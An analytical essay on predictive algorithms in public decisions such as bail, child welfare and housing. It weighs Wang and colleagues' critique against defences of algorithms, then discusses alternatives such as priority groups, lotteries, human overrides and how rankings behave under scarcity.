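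### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for individuals and an institution makes decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. An example is a college that uses machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and admits them on that basis. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is not using predictive optimisation, because people wrote the rule. Nor is one that trains a model to copy its admissions officers, because the model imitates past judgements instead of predicting an outcome.

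Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, including *New York Times* stories about algorithms, academic papers and data science competitions. They found 47 possible applications and chose eight that were widespread, still in use and important in people's lives. Their project page lists what each one predicts.

| Tool | What it predicts | What the institution decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
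| COMPAS | Re-arrest or a missed court date | Whether to release a defendant before trial |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated reports about a child | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Success after joining a firm | Whom to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Staying enrolled or graduating | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Loan repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
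| Facebook's suicide prediction | An assessment that someone is at high risk | Whether to send someone to check on them |
| ImpactPro | Medical costs | Who joins a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to offer life insurance |

They argue that seven shortcomings affect all eight.

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, since a student who is likely to leave college may be moving to another city rather than struggling.
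2. The target variable may not match the construct, as when an employer judges flight attendants by whether they stay for a year.
3. The people a tool scores may differ from those in its data, and in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and a formula using two facts about a defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
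5. When groups have different rates of the outcome, their error rates will usually differ too, and adjusting the algorithm does nothing about the causes.
6. People often can't challenge a decision effectively, as in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud in a scandal that brought down the government.
7. People adapt to the tool, and a defendant whom COMPAS asks whether "a hungry person has a right to steal" can guess which answer helps.

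The version published in 2024 concludes that these problems cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms", because they undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. It places the burden of evidence on developers and lists questions for them to answer. A draft from February 2023 made the stronger claim that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". The project page still describes them as illegitimate by default.

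### From recurring flaws to a presumption

The draft justifies this default as follows. The public has accepted these systems because of what developers promised, so a system that breaks those promises lacks legitimacy. The seven flaws arise from steps that every developer has to take, and no technical fix removes them, so new systems will probably have them too. People should therefore presume that new systems fall short until someone shows otherwise.

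The eight cases give this prediction less support than they seem to. Eight tools and seven flaws make 56 combinations, and for 34 of them the researchers had only partial or circumstantial evidence. They had concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws in both COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, but of none in Velogica. They reply that evidence is often partial because companies are secretive, which is fair, but secrecy doesn't show that a flaw is serious. They also searched partly through news stories, and journalists have more reason to write about an algorithm that has gone wrong.

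The claim that the flaws come from the method itself is more persuasive, but it doesn't show how serious they are. The statin threshold has several of them in a mild form. It uses risk in place of benefit, it relies on data from past patients, and a patient could lie about smoking. Few people would call it illegitimate for those reasons, especially since the patient makes the final choice.

A tool that performs less well than its developer claimed is also not necessarily worse than the alternative. Epic, a health software company, said that its sepsis tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. A 2021 study put the figure at 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The tool missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, so it may well have done harm by wasting nurses' attention. Yet Boussina and colleagues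 (2024) found a reduction in deaths after the introduction of a different sepsis system. Their before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but results this far apart are a reason to judge each tool separately.

The demand that developers justify their tools holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on most tools being bad. Courts and welfare agencies exercise power over people who can't go elsewhere, and that power needs a justification. Developers also have the data that would show whether a tool is justified, whereas outsiders found it hard to learn much about Velogica. Wang and colleagues ask for less justification from a travel agency that predicts who will want a holiday than from a court that predicts crime, and less for a tool that hands out opportunities than for one that imposes burdens.

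A presumption against new tools has a drawback, because it leaves the existing method in place without the same scrutiny. In Illinois in 1926, for example, the existing method was an office that sold paroles. The draft partly allows for this by saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms.

### Do judges and hand-written rules have the same flaws?

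Most of the seven flaws also affect human judgement. A judge who jails the defendants who seem most dangerous is predicting risk, not estimating what jail will change. Judges learn about reoffending mainly from arrests, and they can't equalise every kind of error between groups any more than COMPAS can. One difference is scale, since a judge's mistaken belief affects the cases in one courtroom, while a tool sold across the country repeats its mistake wherever it is used.

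*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook that shares two authors with Wang and colleagues' paper, argues that automated decisions should not be compared with a single person's judgement. Institutions seldom let one official decide as they please about a loan or a college place. They have rules, several people with set roles, and a duty to give reasons, because individuals are inconsistent and their reasoning is hard to discern. According to the chapter, a decision can be arbitrary when an official applies a rule inconsistently, or consistently applies one that makes no sense, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software largely removes inconsistency but can make a senseless rule more rigid.

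Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang also reject comparing algorithms with unfettered human judgement, but they use the point to defend algorithms. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), they examine how US agencies distribute housing vouchers and school funding. Officials mostly use what Johnson and Zhang call categorical prioritisation. They choose by hand which facts count, turn amounts such as income into categories, and decide which categories come first. A household just below an income limit may therefore qualify while one just above it gets nothing. Officials seldom state exactly what the categories are for or test whether they work, and groups with political influence can get themselves added. Johnson and Zhang think researchers have neglected these problems and predictive algorithms could sometimes narrow inequalities.

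Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test hand-written rules if they chose to, and that a well-designed points formula can be about as accurate as machine learning and still simple enough to calculate by hand. This is a good reply where such a formula exists, but it means accepting that rules need testing as much as models do.

Hand-written rules can also fail badly when implemented in software. The textbook chapter describes a system, built without machine learning, that decided how much home care disabled people would receive. An assessor answered "none" to a question about foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. That person needed an official who could see that the answer was absurd and had the authority to change the result.

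### Can people inspect the choice?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue for algorithms on different grounds in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, saying that they leave a record of choices people would otherwise make unobserved. They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that uses past data to build it. To build the scoring program, somebody has to specify an outcome for it to predict. A police force that wants "good officers" must decide whether to predict arrests or rapport with the community, and the choice will change whom it hires.

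An investigator with access to both programs can answer questions that no hiring manager could answer reliably. The average manager spends six seconds on a CV, and nobody can rerun that decision. With the programs, the investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes. They can retrain the model on the same data to check whether the developers did a poor job for some groups. They can also work out how much the chosen outcome, the available facts, the training, and differences that existed before anyone applied each contribute to a gap between groups.

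The argument implies, uncomfortably, that rules forbidding the use of race can make it harder for a model to correct for bias. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white students. A model can correct for this directly only if it includes race, because it can then learn that Black students get better grades at college than their letters suggest.

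Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these benefits depend on rules requiring developers to keep their training data and records of their choices and make them available. Without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Experience supports both points. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the fault in the care-management algorithm because they had its data and objective, but Eric Loomis could not examine how COMPAS had scored him.

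Wang and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they also want developers to account for their choices. The two groups differ mainly over what should happen when no account is available. Inspecting a tool also doesn't give anyone the authority to change it, so a defendant who learns that it predicts re-arrest still has no say in whether it should.

Research can narrow the choice of objective but can't settle it. Waldinger (2019), in *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, used waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to simulate different ways of allocating public housing. Some gave tenants larger gains overall, and others did more for the poorest applicants. Which was better depended on how much society values redistribution. Analysts should calculate such consequences, but in a public programme, officials whom voters can remove should choose between them, openly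 and before signing a contract for software.

### Priority groups

The first COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States show how officials can pursue several goals without combining them in one formula. When doses were scarce, officials set priority groups rather than ranking everyone by their risk of dying, as a programme that maximised lives saved would have done. As Wang and colleagues recount, health workers came early partly because they were exposed to the virus and partly because people felt they had earned it. Other groups included essential workers, who kept the economy going, and people with weakened immune systems. Officials still used prediction when they put older people before younger ones, because age strongly predicts death from the disease.

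People could understand these groups, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come. Officials could also start vaccinating the first groups while still debating the later ones, which was useful when nobody knew how many doses would arrive or how many people would want them.

The main drawback of a simple rule, such as an age limit, is that it is crude. A healthy person just above the limit goes ahead of a frailer person just below it, and some people may die who would have lived under a more exact ranking. Public argument also favours organised groups. Johnson points out in an article by Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy that points systems for housing vouchers often rank homelessness below age and disability, which suggests that advocates for elderly and disabled people have more political power.

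Targeting groups can nevertheless be more efficient than targeting individuals by prediction. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) compare the two in a mathematical model of aid, and find that group targeting does better when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individuals are hard to predict. Suppose a charity can afford 100 grants, and 70% of people in the poorest district need one. If it gives all the grants at random within that district, about 70 will reach people in need. If it instead spends the value of 40 grants on data that identify needy individuals perfectly, it can help only 60. With money for 1,000 grants and the same data cost, individual targeting would help 960 people in need and group targeting about 700.

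### Lotteries among those who qualify

In a partial lottery, an institution sets a minimum standard and draws lots among everyone who meets it. This suits decisions where nobody can tell which qualified applicants will do best, as with many college places and research grants. The institution still has to decide what the minimum is for, but it no longer has to treat tiny differences in score as meaningful. Lotteries also make evaluation easier, as they did in the US unemployment programme.

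Lotteries ignore differences in need above the minimum, so a family in a slightly crowded flat may win a home while a family sleeping in a car loses. They can also give people almost no chance of winning. *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* reports odds of one in 592 in one set of New York City housing lotteries. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail, where people have a strong claim to equal treatment.

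Lotteries are unpopular too. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed 4,378 American parents about a school district with too few tutors. They asked each parent to compare an algorithm with one other method, chosen at random. The algorithm seemed fairer than a weighted lottery to 81% of the parents who compared the two, and fairer than a simple rule to 61%. Only 54% to 56% preferred it to counsellors' judgement or parents' requests.

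The parents then read that the algorithm had wrongly given low need ratings to children who moved often, because it lacked their earlier test scores. Most of those who had called the algorithm fairer now opposed using it, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children were most likely to lose out. The survey measured opinions about an imaginary district and did not test how well any method taught children, but it suggests that public support for an algorithm can depend on whether people have heard about its errors.

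### Overrides and public participation

An institution can keep a score and let staff depart from it if they record their reasons. Staff can then act on goals that the formula omits, and their written reasons show which goals those are. Field evidence on overrides is mixed. Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, overrides seem to have reduced racial disparity. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the screening tool's scores alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that the staff's decisions narrowed it. Staff may override a score out of prejudice as well as mercy, so somebody has to check the overrides as well as the scores.

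Agencies can also set the objective together with the people it will affect, as the American kidney committee tried to do. That took ten years, and the sickest patients found it hardest to attend the meetings. Such a process loses much of the speed and low cost that make prediction tools attractive.

### When there is too little to share

Every method of choosing leaves the number of places unchanged. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine what happens to ranking as places become scarcer. Under strict ranking, everyone in the highest category gets a place before anyone in the next. If the places run out partway through a category of n people, with B places in all and A people ranked higher, each person in that category has a chance of

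> (B − A)/n

Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the places, such as 70% for families and 30% for single adults.

Suppose a city gives families priority for housing, and 100 newcomers and 100 long-term residents all need it. Eighty of the newcomers live in families, compared with 20 of the residents, and the rest are single.

| Homes available | Method | Newcomers housed | Residents housed | Ratio |
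| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Strict ranking | 8% | 2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 70/30 shares | 6.2% | 3.8% | 1.6 |
| 100 | Strict ranking | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 150 | Strict ranking | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

With ten homes to allocate, an official might see a gap of only six percentage points between newcomers' chances of getting one and other people's, while a resident might see that newcomers are four times as likely to get one. The city never considered how long anyone had lived there.

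Moon and Guha find a milder version of this pattern in shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024. If 5% of the shelter population received housing and families came first, about 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people would get it. Refugee claimants would be 26% more likely than others to be housed, compared with 13% more likely under 70/30 shares.

Such a gap isn't necessarily unfair. If families need housing more, a group with more families should receive more of it, and weighted shares narrow the gap by giving some homes to people the city considers less needy. The model also covers only one round of allocation with simple rules, and the 70/30 split was arbitrary. But it shows that a ranking people would accept when most of them get help can cause resentment when hardly any do. Moon and Guha warn governments not to treat better targeting as a reason to provide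 less.

Street Sheet's opinion piece *The Hunger Games of Homeless Services* argues that ranking homeless people distracts officials from the housing shortage. It quotes the law professor Gary Blasi, who says that homelessness is not a systems engineering problem but "a carpentry problem". Increasing the supply of homes serves the original goal most directly, because people who get a home no longer need a high score. Some fields also have a cheap way to reduce the number of people who need ranking. The court reminders in New York cut missed court dates in a field trial without anyone having to decide which defendants were the riskiest.

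Housing is much more expensive. The 5% in Moon and Guha's example is 468 people, so housing everyone in the city's shelters would require places for roughly 8,900 more people. Building them would take years, and meanwhile the city would still have to choose who moved in first.
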